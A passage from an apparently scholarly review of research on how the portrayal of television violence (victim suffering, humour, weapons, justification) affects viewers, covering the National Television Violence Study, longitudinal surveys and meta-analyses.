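In the other experiment, by Hartmann, a confederate first insulted some of the participants and made neutral remarks to the rest. Each participant then watched one of three films. The control film showed boys playing basketball. In the other two, the game turned into a fist fight. One of these focused on the attacker's punches, kicks and angry face, and the other on the victim, with close-ups of his face and the sound of his groans.

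Both versions of the fight increased aggression compared with the basketball game. Among participants who had not been insulted, aggression was lower after the victim's version than after the attacker's, but the difference was not statistically significant. After the victim's version, insulted participants were more aggressive than uninsulted ones. Gordon took this to mean that anger had overcome the restraining effect of the close-ups. That is possible, but insults make people more aggressive anyway, so the comparison does not show that the close-ups failed to restrain the insulted participants or that they enjoyed seeing the victim in pain.

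In his own, larger experiment, Gordon showed 283 boys aged roughly 12 to 15 one of three clips from the film *The Chase*, each about four and a half minutes long. One showed three men beating a sheriff, who ended up bloody, swollen and slurring his words. The second showed the same beating, but Gordon had filtered out the red of the blood and cut most other signs of injury. The third showed the same characters in scenes without violence.

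The boys then answered questions about what they would do in situations that might provoke them. In one, they imagined a football practice at which they had a clear chance to tackle a bully. Their choices ranged from stopping the play to putting him in hospital for a long time. Total scores could range from 6 to 33. The average, calculated from Gordon's figures for each subgroup, was 19.5 after the beating with visible injuries, 19.5 after the beating without them and 19.8 after the peaceful scenes.

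The beating did not raise aggression above the level after a peaceful scene, with or without the injuries, so there was no increase for the injuries to reduce. The result may mean that suffering has no effect on viewers, or that a short clip and a questionnaire could not detect any effect of violence. Boys might also say they would respond to a bully in one way and then act differently on the field. The boys did notice the injuries, since they rated that version as more violent, but they did not find it significantly less acceptable. This is a problem for the idea that injuries reduce aggression by making viewers disapprove of the violence.

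Two further studies are relevant to this argument but tested something else. Gordon cites Bramel, Taub and Blum (1968), in which a man insulted the participants, who were then less punitive towards him if they had seen him suffer. Seeing him suffer may have satisfied their wish for revenge, which the suffering of a film character cannot do so directly. Malamuth and Check (1985) studied men's reactions to recorded descriptions of sexual encounters, including rape. They varied whether the woman responded with arousal or disgust, and examined the men's beliefs about whether women enjoy being forced. This is important evidence about false portrayals of a victim's reaction, but it concerns attitudes, not behaviour.

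An experiment with younger children gives some support to the idea that unpleasant feelings restrain aggression. Ekman and colleagues filmed the faces of five- and six-year-olds as they watched violent scenes from the crime series *The Untouchables*, and judges rated their expressions. After watching, each child could press a button to help or hurt another child who was supposedly playing a game in the next room. According to the summary in Comstock, Rubinstein and Murray's *Television and Social Behavior*, boys who looked pleased during the violence later did more hurting, while those who looked sad played less aggressively. These correlations were between 0.5 and 0.6.

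The analysis included only 15 boys, and in a sample that small a correlation must exceed about 0.51 to be statistically significant. The judges also rated 11 emotions, which made a strong correlation more likely to appear by chance. The pattern did not appear among boys who watched sports, so cheerful boys were not simply more aggressive in general. But boys who enjoy violence may already have been more aggressive before the experiment. Girls showed no consistent pattern, although their range of expressions was similar to the boys'.

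### The case against showing suffering

Scenes of suffering may restrain viewers less once they have seen many of them. Gordon himself raised the objection that viewers who repeatedly see blood and pain may need more of it before they regard something as violent, and that the anxiety that once held them back may fade. Feshbach likewise warned that constant, detailed depictions of violence and its consequences could make viewers indifferent to those consequences in real life. Psychologists call this loss of emotional reaction desensitisation. On this view, adding suffering to every fight may reduce aggression in the short term but weaken viewers' restraint over several years.

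Gordon saw a possible parallel in his earlier research with Greenberg, which found that 10- and 11-year-old boys from low-income families rated television violence as less violent and more acceptable than middle-class boys did. Gordon pointed out that boys from low-income families tended to see more violence in their neighbourhoods and on television. But the two groups also differed in many other ways. By about age 14, they no longer disagreed about how violent the scenes were, though they still differed in how acceptable they found them. The comparison also did not separate violence with visible suffering from violence without it.

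If all violence dulls viewers' reactions, hiding the victim's injuries will not prevent that. The objection from desensitisation favours hiding injuries only if scenes with suffering dull reactions more than the same scenes without it. Testing this would require showing two groups the same violent programmes for several weeks, with the injuries visible to only one group. Both groups would then watch a new scene of suffering and have an opportunity to hurt someone. The experiments by Tannenbaum and Goranson, Hartmann and Gordon each used a single film, so they cannot show whether the restraint lasts. At present, desensitisation is a good reason to be cautious about recommending more gore, but it is not evidence that concealing injuries is safer.

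### Humour and weapons

The usual evidence on humour comes from experiments in which the joke itself was hostile. Hwang cites work by Berkowitz (1970) and Baron (1978). Berkowitz had women listen to either a hostile or a milder comedian, and angry women were harsher towards another person after the hostile one. Baron compared hostile with harmless humour. Neither experiment added a joke to a violent scene, so neither can show whether humour makes viewers more likely to copy the violence. A joke could make the attack seem trivial, but it could also put viewers in a good mood, which is one reason Feshbach gave for expecting fiction to reduce aggression.

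Research on weapons has a similar gap. In Berkowitz and LePage's 1967 experiment, angry men gave more electric shocks when a shotgun and a revolver were lying nearby than when there were no weapons. Priming would predict this, although later attempts to repeat the result had mixed success. But the guns were in the room rather than on screen. To test weapons as a contextual feature, researchers would have to show the same attack with and without a gun, which is difficult because a shooting and a punch usually differ in how much harm they do.

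The table counts experiments described above that tried to vary the feature in violent material, or how viewers understood it, and then measured aggression or approval of violence.

| Feature | Direct tests | Direction of result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believing that violence is real | 6 | More aggression after "real" violence in five; ambiguous in one | Measures of aggression in general; little evidence on preschool children |
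| Cartoon or lifelike appearance | 1 | About as much aggression after the cartoon | Young children may not see the difference as one of realism |
| Attractive attacker | 1 | More aggression after violent superheroes | Power, success and a good cause may explain the result |
| Identification with the attacker | 1 | More aggression | Viewers followed an instruction to imagine themselves as the protagonist |
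| Victim's suffering | 3 on aggression, 1 on attitudes | Less aggression in one; mixed or no difference in the others | Single exposures; one unpublished and one based on a questionnaire |
| Humour | 0 | Unknown | Experiments tested hostile jokes without a violent scene |
| Weapons | 0 | Unknown | The best-known experiment used guns in the room |

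## The National Television Violence Study: what was counted and found

In 1994 researchers at four American universities set out to measure how often television showed violence in ways that experiments suggested viewers were likely to copy. They took the results of earlier experiments as established, drew a list of features from them, and looked for those features in more than 8,000 hours of programmes.

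### A study paid for by the cable industry

Barbara Wilson, one of the researchers, tells the project's history in an encyclopedia article, *National Television Violence Study*. In the early 1990s Congress was considering numerous bills to regulate television content. In 1993 Senator Paul Simon and other policymakers called on the entertainment industry to examine how it depicted violence. The National Cable Television Association, which represents cable companies, responded by commissioning the study for $3.3 million.

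The television industry paid for the study and had an interest in the result, so the project had an advisory council to protect the researchers' independence. Its members came from 17 national organisations, including the American Academy of Pediatrics and the American Medical Association, but a third of them represented entertainment bodies such as the Producers Guild of America. The contract excluded several kinds of programme, including breaking news, game shows and religious broadcasts. Hwang adds sport to the list and puts the excluded share at 14% of the programmes sampled in the third season. News is probably the most important omission, because several experiments had found more aggression after people watched violence they believed was real.

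Even so, the results were unfavourable to the sponsor. More than 80% of programmes on premium cable channels contained violence, the largest share for any type of channel. On public television, the share was less than 20%.

Wilson was on the University of California, Santa Barbara team that analysed entertainment programmes and produced the study's best-known figures. Teams in Texas, Wisconsin and North Carolina studied reality programmes, ratings and public-service announcements.

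### What counted as violence

The researchers counted something as violence only if a character intended physical harm to a living being, though the attacker or victim could be a cartoon animal. An insult would not count, and neither would an accident, such as a hunter tripping and shooting his friend. The definition covered credible threats, actual attacks, and the results of violence that happened off screen, such as a body on the floor.

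Other researchers have defined violence differently. The Federal Trade Commission's *A Review of Research on the Impact of Violence in Entertainment Media* (2000) cites a comparison in which counts of television violence ranged from 5.4 to 38 acts an hour. Some of the studies compared had included verbal aggression and accidents, so much of the range reflects differences in definition rather than in what was on television.

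The sample covered three seasons, from 1994–95 to 1996–97, and 23 channels: the four main commercial networks, three independent stations in Los Angeles, public television, 12 basic cable channels and three premium ones. For each channel, the researchers chose programmes at random over several months until they had filled a "composite week" from 6 a.m. to 11 p.m. every day. This gives 23 channels × 17 hours × 7 days = 2,737 hours a year, usually given as about 2,700. Not all of these hours were eligible for coding. In the first season, the researchers examined 2,693 programmes lasting about 2,500 hours, according to *National Television Violence Study, Volume 1* (1997), edited by Seawell.

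Earlier studies had typically used 80 to 120 hours of television, mostly from three networks. The National Television Violence Study chose programmes individually, which kept one unusual week from dominating the results. The rival *UCLA Television Violence Report*, from the UCLA Center for Communication Policy, avoided the same problem by covering every series on the broadcast networks instead of sampling one or two weeks.

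### Eight features and three kinds of harm

In *Measuring television violence*, Kunkel, Wilson and colleagues announced that the project would record the context of violence as well as its occurrence, to separate gratuitous violence from violence in socially constructive programmes. To decide which contextual features mattered, they reviewed earlier studies and found 80 experiments that had varied at least one. They then predicted how each feature would affect three kinds of harm: learning aggression, fear of becoming a victim, and desensitisation.

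| Feature | Learning aggression | Fear | Desensitisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive perpetrator | More | – | – |
| Justified motive | More (less if unjustified) | – | – |
| Guns, knives and similar weapons | More | – | – |
| Extensive or graphic violence | More | More | More |
| Realism | More | More | – |
| Reward, or no punishment | More (less if condemned) | More | – |
| Victim's pain and suffering | Less | – | – |
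| Humour | More | – | More |

A dash means the researchers expected no effect or had too little evidence to predict one. "Learning aggression" included attitudes as well as behaviour, so it is much broader than imitation.

Some of the predictions in the table have stronger evidence than others, although they all look equally firm there. The prediction about humour relies on experiments with hostile comedy, and the one about weapons relies partly on an experiment with guns in the room. Hwang's sources for extensive and graphic violence include a long-term survey of children's viewing by Lefkowitz and colleagues, which did not vary how graphic a scene was.

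Two of the predictions can also conflict. The version of *The Chase* in which Gordon showed a sheriff bloody and swollen would count as graphic, which should increase learning, and as showing the victim's suffering, which should reduce it. The table doesn't show which effect would be larger.

### Incidents, scenes and programmes

The researchers coded violence at three levels because some features can change from one act to the next, while others depend on how the story ends. The smallest unit was the incident, in which one perpetrator uses one type of act against one target. A new incident began whenever any of these changed. A scene was a series of related incidents without a significant break in the violence, such as a bar fight. The largest unit was the whole programme.

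Each year, more than 50 undergraduates coded the programmes after about 40 hours of classes and 20 hours of practice. They worked alone, but every week half of them coded the same programme so that the researchers could check whether they agreed. Wilson reports agreement of at least 80% on nearly all the measures.

Hwang's figures for the third season are less reassuring. The median reliability score was 0.91 for whether violence was justified, but 0.74 for whether a character was good or bad and 0.70 for how much pain the victim showed. The last two judgements are central to the study's conclusions. The coders also sometimes disagreed about where one incident ended and the next began. In the median test, only 68% of them came within 20% of the most common count.

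By contrast, the median score for recognising an antiviolence theme was a perfect 1.0. This may be less impressive than it looks, because so few programmes had such a theme. If the score measured simple agreement, coders who always answered "no" would also have scored 1.0, and would rarely have been wrong.

### Coding one invented scene

Suppose in a cartoon a fox raises a rolling pin and threatens to hit a baker unless he hands over his money. A dog, the hero of the series, runs in and punches the fox three times. The fox crashes through a brick wall, gets up unhurt and runs away. The baker cheers and gives the dog a cake, and the dog makes a joke about dough.

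The coder first divides the scene into two incidents, because the perpetrator, the target and the type of act all change when the dog arrives. The three punches belong to the same incident. These are the codes that Hwang's summary of the rules would probably produce:

| Measure | Unit | Fox threatens baker | Dog punches fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of act | Incident | Credible threat | Physical attack |
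| Character of the perpetrator | Incident | Bad | Good |
| Reason | Incident | Personal gain | Protecting life |
| Justified | Incident | No | Yes |
| Weapon | Incident | Unconventional object | Body only |
| Pain and harm shown | Incident | Not applicable | None |
| Harm likely in real life | Incident | Not applicable | Extreme |
| Reward | Scene | Present | Present |
| Punishment | Scene | Present | Present |
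| Blood and gore | Scene | None | None |
| Humour | Scene | Present | Present |
| Realism | Programme | Fantasy | Fantasy |

The coder judges likely harm by imagining the same thing happening to a person of average size. Going through a brick wall would cause severe injuries, and the cartoon shows none, so the coder records the harm shown as unrealistically mild. The coder also watches the next scene before coding reward and punishment, because the dog might be rewarded there, for example with a medal from the mayor. After watching the whole programme, the coder decides whether it showed any lasting harm, whether its bad characters ever suffered for what they did, and whether it had an antiviolence theme.

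The rules counted violence as punishment when a third party used it to stop an attacker, so the dog's punches count as punishment for the fox. The scene would therefore not appear among those without punishment, although the dog gets only praise and cake, and a child might well conclude that its violence had been rewarded.

Hwang's analysis applied each scene's codes to every incident in it. Good characters appeared in scenes with punishment 41% of the time and bad characters 39%. Heroes and villains who fight each other share a scene and therefore its codes, so these similar percentages do not establish that both were punished equally often.

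### What the researchers found

Wilson gives these results for the three seasons together:

| Finding | Share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Contained violence | 60% | All programmes |
| Good character started the violence | Nearly 40% | Violent incidents |
| No physical harm or pain to the victim | About half | Violent incidents |
| Act would kill or incapacitate in real life | More than half | Violent incidents |
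| No remorse, criticism or penalty at the time | 71% | Violent scenes |
| Humorous context | About 40% | Violent scenes |
| Bad characters never punished | More than a third | Violent programmes |
| Lasting harm to family, friends or community | 15% | Violent programmes |
| Antiviolence theme | Less than 5% | Violent programmes |

The study found that 86% of violent scenes on American television showed no blood, a figure cited in a later Surgeon General's review of media violence. The review also reports that, among incidents with an actual attack, 58% showed no pain and 47% showed no harm. *The Effects of Television Violence on Children* (Kunkel, 2007), US Senate testimony by another of the study's researchers, called this pattern "sanitized" and "glamorized".

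The figure for good characters is less certain than the others. For the third season, Hwang reports that good characters were involved in 28% of about 16,000 violent incidents, while Wilson's figure is nearly 40%. Much of the difference may come from which incidents are included in the total. Hwang counted 4,731 incidents with good perpetrators and 7,200 with bad ones. Those with good perpetrators make up 40% of these two groups combined, but only about 30% of all 16,000 incidents, which also include those with neutral or mixed characters.

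Kunkel testified that the main measures changed by no more than a percentage point or two from year to year. UCLA Center for Communication Policy (1997), however, reported improvement in its second survey in series, cinema films shown on television and trailers for programmes, although reality specials with footage of animals attacking people had become a new problem. Both results may be right, because the UCLA researchers concentrated on the broadcast networks, which made up only four of the 23 channels in the larger study.

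### Percentages of different things

Nobody was punished in 71% of violent scenes, but bad characters escaped punishment altogether in only a little more than a third of violent programmes. Both figures can be true because punishment may come late in a programme. If a film has ten fights and the police arrest the villain after the last one, nine scenes lack punishment, but the villain has still been punished. Wilson considers the figure for scenes especially worrying for children under seven, who focus on what happens immediately and may not connect an arrest with a fight half an hour earlier.

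A percentage of programmes can also misrepresent how much violence appears in a particular context, because some programmes contain far more violence than others. Only 15% of violent programmes showed lasting harm, but in Hwang's third-season data, about 29% of violent incidents occurred in those that did, so these programmes must have contained more incidents than average. Just under 5% of programmes had an antiviolence theme, but they accounted for only about 2.5% of incidents, probably because such programmes contain less violence. Hwang's percentages leave out neutral and mixed characters, so the comparison is approximate.

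People who report the results sometimes change the unit without noticing. *Study Finds Violence Is Prevalent in Children's TV Shows* (Walsh, 1998) reports that one in four violent depictions included a gun, while Kunkel gives 25% as the share of violent programmes with a gun. Both could be true only if guns were concentrated in a minority of programmes, so one of them probably has the wrong unit. Kunkel also refers to 6,000 violent incidents a week across the 23 channels, far fewer than Hwang's 16,000.

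### High-risk portrayals and cartoons

The researchers called a scene a "high-risk portrayal" if it combined five features: an attractive perpetrator, justified violence, no punishment, little harm to the victim, and apparent realism. The dog's rescue of the baker has an attractive hero, a good reason for the violence, and an unhurt victim. It would count as unpunished only if the coder looked at what happened to the dog and ignored the fox.

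Whether the rescue seems realistic depends on the viewer's age. The researchers assumed that older children dismiss cartoons as unreal but that children under seven often do not, citing Nikken and Peeters (1988) and Wright and colleagues (1994) on how young children confuse fantasy with reality. The same cartoon could therefore be high-risk for a four-year-old but not for a ten-year-old. They found that most high-risk portrayals for children under seven were in cartoons.

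Hwang's data on children's programmes help to explain the result. About 63% of violent incidents there took place in humorous scenes, compared with just over 40% on television as a whole, and only about 2% took place in scenes with blood. Good characters also committed violence more often, at 3.3 incidents an hour compared with 1.8. In children's programmes, good characters visibly caused extreme harm in 11% of the incidents coded for harm, compared with 6% for bad characters. Hwang took this as a sign of lower risk because it shows children that violence hurts, but it also means that good characters did more of the worst damage.

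The researchers estimated that an average American preschool child who watches mostly cartoons sees more than 500 high-risk portrayals a year, or roughly ten a week. In Senate testimony about ratings, Kunkel (2001) put children's viewing at about 20 hours a week, which would mean one such portrayal about every two hours. The estimate covers only what children see, not whether they copy it.

Its importance depends on whether cartoons affect young children as much as realistic violence does. The experiment with the cartoon cat is evidence that they do. Wilson instead cites Friedrich and Stein for the claim that young children readily imitate violent cartoon characters, but the aggression Friedrich and Stein observed may not have been imitation.

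### The V-chip and later studies

The study soon became part of the argument over the V-chip, a device that lets parents block programmes according to their ratings. Congress made it compulsory in new television sets in 1996. Representative Edward Markey, who supported the law, claimed that the cable industry had begun the study to stop the V-chip. He thought the first report had instead become one of the strongest arguments for it, because it disproved the industry's claim that voluntary action was working. He quoted its findings that violence went unpunished in 73% of violent scenes and that only 4% of violent programmes had an antiviolence theme.

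The ratings that the V-chip reads, however, reflected little of the study's work on context. In his 2001 testimony, Kunkel described an episode of the cartoon *Beast Wars* in which hunters in a helicopter cheerfully shoot animals that cannot fire back. The episode was rated suitable for children aged seven and over.

Broadcasters rejected the final report in 1998. John Earnhardt of the National Association of Broadcasters told Walsh that the vast majority of television violence was on pay cable. If he meant the premium channels, the study does not support his claim. Those channels had the highest share of violent programmes, but they were only three of the 23 channels, so most violent programmes must have been on other channels.

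Researchers in Britain and Portugal used the coding scheme on their own countries' television. *Prime-time television*, by Smith, Nathanson and Wilson, also used a random sample of 23 American channels, and found violence in about two out of three programmes whatever the time of day. *Engaging in violence on American television* (Wilson, Colvin and Smith, 2002) compared child, teenage and adult perpetrators, and found that the younger ones appeared disproportionately in programmes and on channels aimed at children, who may be especially ready to copy people of their own age.

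*Portraying Power Dynamics* (2013) examined justification, remorse and consequences in 106 American prime-time programmes from 2012, but its coding scheme differed from the National Television Violence Study's. Its definition of violence included violence against oneself, and it coded each main character once per programme instead of coding each incident. Its results therefore cannot show whether television had become more or less "sanitized" since the 1990s.

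### What counting programmes cannot show

The study classed a programme as risky if it had features that earlier experiments had linked with aggression, so finding more of these programmes adds no evidence that the features cause aggression. If new experiments showed that jokes make viewers less likely to copy violence, the study's count of humorous scenes would still be correct, but a high count would become reassuring.

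Wilson acknowledges that a content analysis cannot test effects on an audience. The final report, as quoted by Walsh, was less careful and stated that the study "shows conclusively" that the likely effect of televised violence is to contribute to learning aggression. The study could establish only how often television used portrayals that other research had linked to aggression. In 2007 Kunkel made a stronger claim, telling senators that television violence harms large numbers of children and significantly increases violence in society. He had other research to support this claim, which the study's percentages could not establish.

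Earnhardt made the opposite mistake when he asked why violent crime was falling if the researchers were right. The study had found that violence on television was steady, which gives no reason to expect crime to rise. Crime also has many other causes, so national crime figures could not confirm or refute predictions about how a scene affects its viewers.

The predictions also give each feature a single direction of effect, although the direction may depend on the viewer. In Geen and Stonner's boxing experiment, for example, angry and calm men responded in opposite ways, but the table of predictions would show only "more". The television study's researchers did warn that the same portrayal can affect audiences differently, and that family, friends, education and access to weapons can all change the outcome. The coders could not account for any of this because they had no information about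 who was watching.

The Surgeon General's later review was more cautious than the study. It described the evidence that features of the content change the effect of media violence as limited, and said that few studies had tested for this. Many of the 80 experiments behind the study's predictions had no neutral film for comparison, which may partly explain why the review found so few relevant tests.

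### Whether the features add up

The idea of a high-risk portrayal implies that the five features are more dangerous together than apart. Hwang pointed out that most experiments had varied only one or two of them, and asked whether each additional feature multiplies the risk and which matters most. The study did not resolve either question. It weighted all five features equally and applied the high-risk label only when all of them were present. The scene of the dog punching the fox would not have qualified if the fox had howled in pain, even though a child might have copied it just as readily.

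The list is open to dispute. The Federal Trade Commission's review, which also drew on the study, describes the most dangerous combination as including humour in place of the mild consequences for the victim on Wilson's list.

These features do not occur independently on television. In Hwang's data, 64% of violence by good characters was justified, compared with 5% of violence by bad ones. A viewer who sees an attractive attacker will therefore usually see a justified attack too, and their effects would be hard to separate in a survey of viewers. About a third of good characters' violence was unjustified. None of that third could count as high-risk, although it is close to the combination that worried Lachlan, a likeable attacker with an unacceptable motive.

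An experiment could settle how the five features combine, but it would have to be large. If each feature is either present or absent, a scene has 32 possible versions. With about 25 viewers per version, as in Lachlan's experiment, the study would need about 800 people, and more if it added a neutral film or separated angry viewers from calm ones.

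## Surveys and meta-analyses: do the features matter outside single experiments?

Most experiments on portrayal measured aggression within minutes of showing a short film. To learn whether the same features matter over a whole childhood, researchers have to ask children what they watch and what they think of it, then follow them for years. Huesmann, Moise-Titus, Podolski and Eron did this in a study published in 2003. They assessed 557 American children in 1977 and 1978, and interviewed 329 of them again about 15 years later, when they were in their early twenties.

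### From childhood viewing to adult aggression

The 2003 review by Anderson and colleagues, which Huesmann co-wrote, summarises the results. When the participants were children, their classmates named those who pushed others or told lies to get others into trouble. The researchers measured how much violent television each child watched, how strongly the child identified with aggressive characters, and how true to life the child thought violent programmes were. Children at the top of the realism scale thought the programmes showed life "just like it really is".

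The correlation between watching violent television as a child and being aggressive as an adult was 0.21 for men and 0.19 for women. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.) For physical aggression alone, the figures were 0.17 and 0.15. Among men, 42% of those who had often watched violent programmes as boys had pushed, grabbed or shoved their spouses, compared with 22% of those who had watched them much less. Among women, 17% of the frequent viewers had shoved, punched, beaten or choked someone who made them angry, compared with 4% of the others.

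The association remained when the researchers controlled for parents' education and children's achievement at school, according to the Surgeon General's 2001 review. Aggressive children did not go on to watch significantly more violence, so their taste for violent programmes probably does not explain the whole result. Something the researchers did not measure might still explain it by causing both the viewing and the aggression. The follow-up also missed about four in ten of the original children, and nobody knows whether the same pattern held among them.

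### Two risk factors or a moderator

Children who identified with aggressive characters, or who thought violent programmes were realistic, were more aggressive both one year and 15 years later. Either factor is a moderator only if watching violence adds more to aggression among the children who have that factor, and this finding alone does not show that. If watching a lot of violence adds 2 points to a child's later aggression score and identifying adds 1, children who do both will be the most aggressive group, even though watching adds the same 2 points for everyone.

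Anderson and colleagues report that the children most at risk both watched violence and identified with violent characters. This would be true whether identification strengthened the effect of viewing or only added a separate risk. A statistical interaction would point to strengthening, and the 15-year study found one only for males. Similarly, an earlier stage of the research found that viewing alone predicted later aggression among 89 American girls, but among 84 boys only viewing combined with identification did. The results for boys support the idea that identification strengthens the effect of violent television, although a combined score can predict aggression simply because one of its parts does. For perceived realism, Anderson and colleagues report only an association with later aggression, and no evidence that it changed the effect of viewing.

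A child's opinion of a programme's realism is also different from the programme's actual realism, since two children can disagree about the same episode. A boy who sees fights at home and on his street may say, correctly, that a violent series resembles life. He may also be aggressive because of those fights. His answer would then predict his aggression even if television had no effect on him, and making the series less lifelike would not reduce it. This is plausible because living among aggressive families and neighbours was one of the stronger correlates of boys' aggression in a survey by Milavsky and colleagues, which the Federal Trade Commission describes in *A Review of Research on the Impact of Violence in Entertainment Media*.

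Identification has the same problem. Anderson and colleagues suggest that aggressive children may identify more with violent characters, so identification could be partly a result of the aggression it predicts. Feshbach avoided this problem in his riot film experiment by choosing which children would believe the riot was real.

### Other surveys that followed children

An older study by Eron and colleagues began in 1960 with more than 850 children in Columbia County, New York. Boys who watched more violence on television at age eight were more aggressive ten years later, with a correlation of 0.31. The correlation stayed above 0.25 after the researchers controlled for the boys' early aggression, their intelligence and how their parents treated them. They found no such relation among girls.

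Milavsky and colleagues, working for the television company NBC, obtained much weaker results. They surveyed children aged 7 to 16 up to five times over three years and tested whether viewing predicted later aggression over various intervals:

| Group | Intervals tested | Positive correlations | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boys in elementary school | 15 | 12 | 2 |
| Girls in elementary school | 15 | 10 | 3 |
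| Teenage boys | 8 | 6 | 1 |

The NBC team concluded that its data did not support a causal effect. Huesmann and others replied that most of the correlations were positive, which is at least consistent with one. This argument is weak because the same children contributed to many of the intervals, so the 38 results are far from independent. Anderson and colleagues make a better argument. The team had discarded data from many of the most aggressive children, including a quarter of the boys, because it judged that they had not reported their viewing accurately. If aggressive children respond most to violence, leaving them out would have hidden part of the effect.

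Even researchers on the same project have disagreed. Huesmann's American survey was part of a five-country study, and the Dutch researchers published their own analysis in 1992. After controlling for children's intelligence and earlier aggression, they found almost no evidence that watching violent television led to aggression, or that aggression led children to watch it.

Dou and Zhang (2025), in *Longitudinal reciprocal relationship between media violence exposure and aggression*, questioned 259 Chinese junior high school students three times in a year. Exposure to media violence at the first interview predicted aggression at the second, which in turn predicted exposure at the third. Exposure at the second also predicted aggression at the third. The students' sex, their families' economic status and where their families lived did not moderate these relationships, though a survey of 259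 students could easily have missed a modest difference between groups.

All these surveys mainly measured how much violence young people watched, so they provide little evidence about how programmes showed it. Researchers could combine a child's viewing record with the codes from a content analysis, giving each child separate scores for punished and unpunished violence. They would then need children who watched a lot of one and little of the other, who may be hard to find.

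### How a meta-analysis tests a feature

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into an average, usually giving larger studies more weight. To test a moderator, the analyst sorts the studies into groups and compares their averages. If studies of films with justified violence averaged an effect of 0.30 and studies of films with unjustified violence averaged 0.20, justification would look like a moderator.

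The difference could easily have another cause. Perhaps most researchers who used justified violence insulted college men and gave them a shock machine, while most of those who used unjustified violence watched calm children play. Researchers assigned viewers to films at random within each experiment, but nobody assigned features to experiments at random, so comparing groups of studies shows only a correlation. An analyst can adjust for a few differences, such as anger and age, but not for many when there are only a dozen studies.

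A better method is to use only experiments that showed both versions to comparable viewers, calculate the difference within each experiment, and then average the differences. This keeps the benefit of random assignment. Several of the boxing experiments tested justification this way, but almost no experiments did so for humour or weapons on screen.

The method of a study can matter a great deal, as the results of a 1994 meta-analysis by Paik and Comstock illustrate. They covered 217 studies published between 1957 and 1990. Anderson and colleagues and the Surgeon General's review report these averages:

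| Type of study | Outcome | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | All measures of aggression | 0.38 |
| Experiments | Physical violence against a person | 0.32 |
| Surveys at one point in time | All measures of aggression | 0.19 |
| Surveys at one point in time | Physical aggression | 0.20 |
| Surveys at one point in time | Criminal violence against a person | 0.06 |

The largest average is about six times the smallest, with no change in how the violence was portrayed. A feature that researchers had studied mostly in laboratories, such as justification, would therefore appear more powerful than one they had studied mostly through surveys.

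In 1991 Wood, Wong and Chachere combined experiments in which children or adolescents watched a violent or a control film and then played or talked freely while observers recorded aggression. These conditions are closer to ordinary life than those of experiments that use a shock machine. Violent films increased aggression on average, though not in every experiment. There was only suggestive evidence about what changed the size of the effect, which was marginally larger in laboratories than elsewhere, and among ordinary children than among emotionally disturbed ones. Neither difference concerns how the violence was portrayed, and the second doesn't fit the common belief that troubled children are the most easily influenced.

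Later meta-analyses have also compared viewers or media more than ways of showing violence. *Short-term and long-term effects of violent media on aggression* (2006) combined studies of television, films, games, music and comics. Short-term effects were larger in adults, and long-term effects were larger in children. The paper suggests that a violent scene can immediately activate ideas adults already have, whereas children are still learning theirs. If this is right, laboratory experiments on students may be a poor guide to which features influence children over several years.

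Sherry (2001), in *The Effects of Violent Video Games on Aggression*, found a smaller effect for games than earlier researchers had found for television. Some psychologists had expected the opposite, because players take an active part in the violence. But Sherry compared two bodies of research, so the comparison has the same weakness as comparing films of justified and unjustified violence across studies.

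Violent media may affect beliefs as well as behaviour. *Violent Media and Hostile Appraisals* combined 37 studies with 10,410 participants and found an average correlation of 0.20 between exposure to violent media and seeing hostility in other people's actions, such as taking an ambiguous act as an attack. Someone who sees hostility everywhere will often feel provoked, and in the laboratory justified violence had its clearest effect on people who had been provoked. It is plausible that these two steps connect, but a study would need to test them together to show that they do.

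### What the 2003 review concluded

Anderson and colleagues declared the scientific debate over whether media violence increases aggression "essentially over". They were much more careful about particular features, writing that the way violence is presented "may moderate" viewers' reactions.

They thought the evidence supported an effect of justification and reward, and that violence which merely goes unpunished may also have an effect. They wrote that lifelike violence sometimes produces larger effects. They also suggested that the perpetrator's attractiveness, power and charisma may matter more than similarity to the viewer, citing an experiment from the early 1970s in which African American children imitated white male actors more than African American ones. A single experiment from that period is weak evidence, since white actors may have seemed more powerful to children for reasons outside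 the film.

Anderson and colleagues judged the research on showing harm to the victim too sparse for firm conclusions. Besides the few experiments on a victim's suffering, they cited studies in which viewers who reacted less negatively to violence were more likely to behave aggressively. Those studies are relevant to the worry about desensitisation, but they compared different viewers, so they do not establish that gore made anyone less sensitive or that reduced sensitivity caused aggression. They also thought that the short-term and long-term effects of showing harm might differ.

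Their section on content does not discuss humour as a moderator. They also said that reducing harm by altering violent programmes would first require a much more systematic body of research to identify the most important features. The *National Television Violence Study* had already combined five of these features into a single category of risk.

In 1972 the Surgeon General's Scientific Advisory Committee asked researchers to examine whether labels, contextual cues and other things under producers' control could reduce the effect of violence on vulnerable children. More than three decades later, *Television Viewing and Aggression* still described a "dearth of research" on the conditions that strengthen, weaken or reverse the effect. Researchers had spent most of their effort on whether violent television causes aggression at all, because that was what policymakers wanted to know.

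### Whether there is an effect to moderate

Some researchers think the answer to that question is no, or that nobody has shown otherwise. Jonathan Freedman, a psychologist who has criticised this research since the 1980s, offered two alternative explanations for the laboratory results. Violent films are usually more exciting than the quiet films used for comparison, and excitement can make any reaction stronger. Participants may also do what they think the experimenter wants. For example, a child who watches people hit each other and is then taken to a room with a doll may reasonably conclude that he is supposed to hit it.

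The first objection is weaker against the experiments on portrayal than against the rest of the research. Everyone in the boxing studies watched the same fight, so the films could not differ in excitement, and Geen and Stonner's students rated it about equally exciting whichever story they had heard. The second objection may be stronger against these experiments, because a story about a man who deserves a beating is a fairly strong hint to someone who has just been insulted and now has a shock machine in front of him.

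Christopher Ferguson and others go further. In their "catalyst model", as Dou and Zhang describe it, aggression comes from personality, family violence and similar causes, and media violence at most influences the style of that aggression. On this view, earlier findings came from poor methods, moral panic and publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results but not null ones. Dou and Zhang also cite a meta-analysis of 101 studies of video games and young people that found very small effects on aggression.

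Publication bias could distort the evidence on moderators even more than the average effect. An experiment with ten people in each group can detect a difference between two versions of a film only if the observed difference is large. If only the experiments that detect a difference are published, readers will see an exaggerated effect of the feature. Averaging those experiments would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the exaggeration. Researchers could avoid this by preregistering their experiments, which means publishing the plan before collecting data, and reporting the results whatever they are.

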